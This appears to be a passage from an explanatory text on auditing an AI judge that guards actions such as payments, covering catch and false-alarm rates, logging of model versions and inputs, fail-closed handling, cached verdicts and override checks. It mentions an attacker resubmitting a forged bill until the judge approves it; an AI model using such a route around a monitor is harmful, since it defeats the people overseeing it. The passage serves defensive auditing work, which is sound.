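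The auditor can measure the catch rate by giving the judge cases whose correct verdicts are known. If the judge catches 120 of 200 violations, its true catch rate on cases like these is probably between 53% and 67%. The auditor should report the catch rate separately for known and novel kinds of harm, since a judge could do well on forged bills and badly on leaked documents. The auditor also needs a sample of the judge's flags to estimate the false-alarm rate.

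These rates describe one configuration, so the log has to record the model version, settings, policy and everything the judge read. The auditor can then run the same case several times and see whether the logged verdict is typical. Without the full input, the auditor can't tell whether the judge misread a document or never received it. If the operator changed models in June, a single error rate for the year could hide a much higher rate after the change.

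The log should also record when the judge gave no usable answer. Yang's system sends an action for review if the judge is unavailable or its reply is unreadable, and automated tests confirm this. An auditor can repeat such a test by disconnecting the judge on a copy of the system. Yang's system also stores the judge's verdicts and reuses them for identical requests, so an attacker can't keep resubmitting the same forged bill until the judge approves it. The auditor should check that the log distinguishes stored verdicts from new ones, so that repeats of one verdict aren't counted as separate decisions.

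Overrides need their own checks. The judge's verdicts may vary, but ordinary code combines them with the gate's, so an auditor can repeat that step for every entry in the log. If the judge can add refusals but not overturn the gate's, the log should contain no action that the gate refused and the system allowed. Temporal suggests sending every override to a separate audit record. It also keeps the overridden reasoning, so the auditor can see what each evaluator concluded.

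When a person or a second model reverses a verdict, the auditor should find out who or what reversed it, on what new evidence, and whether the reversal affected later cases. In TellOnce, an agent can appeal a failed check by supplying evidence. A successful appeal applies only to that output, as long as it stays unchanged, and doesn't alter the rule. A bank could adopt the same limit. If a reviewer allows one payment to a new plumber, the auditor should be able to confirm that the guardrail didn't start approving payments to other unfamiliar accounts as a result.
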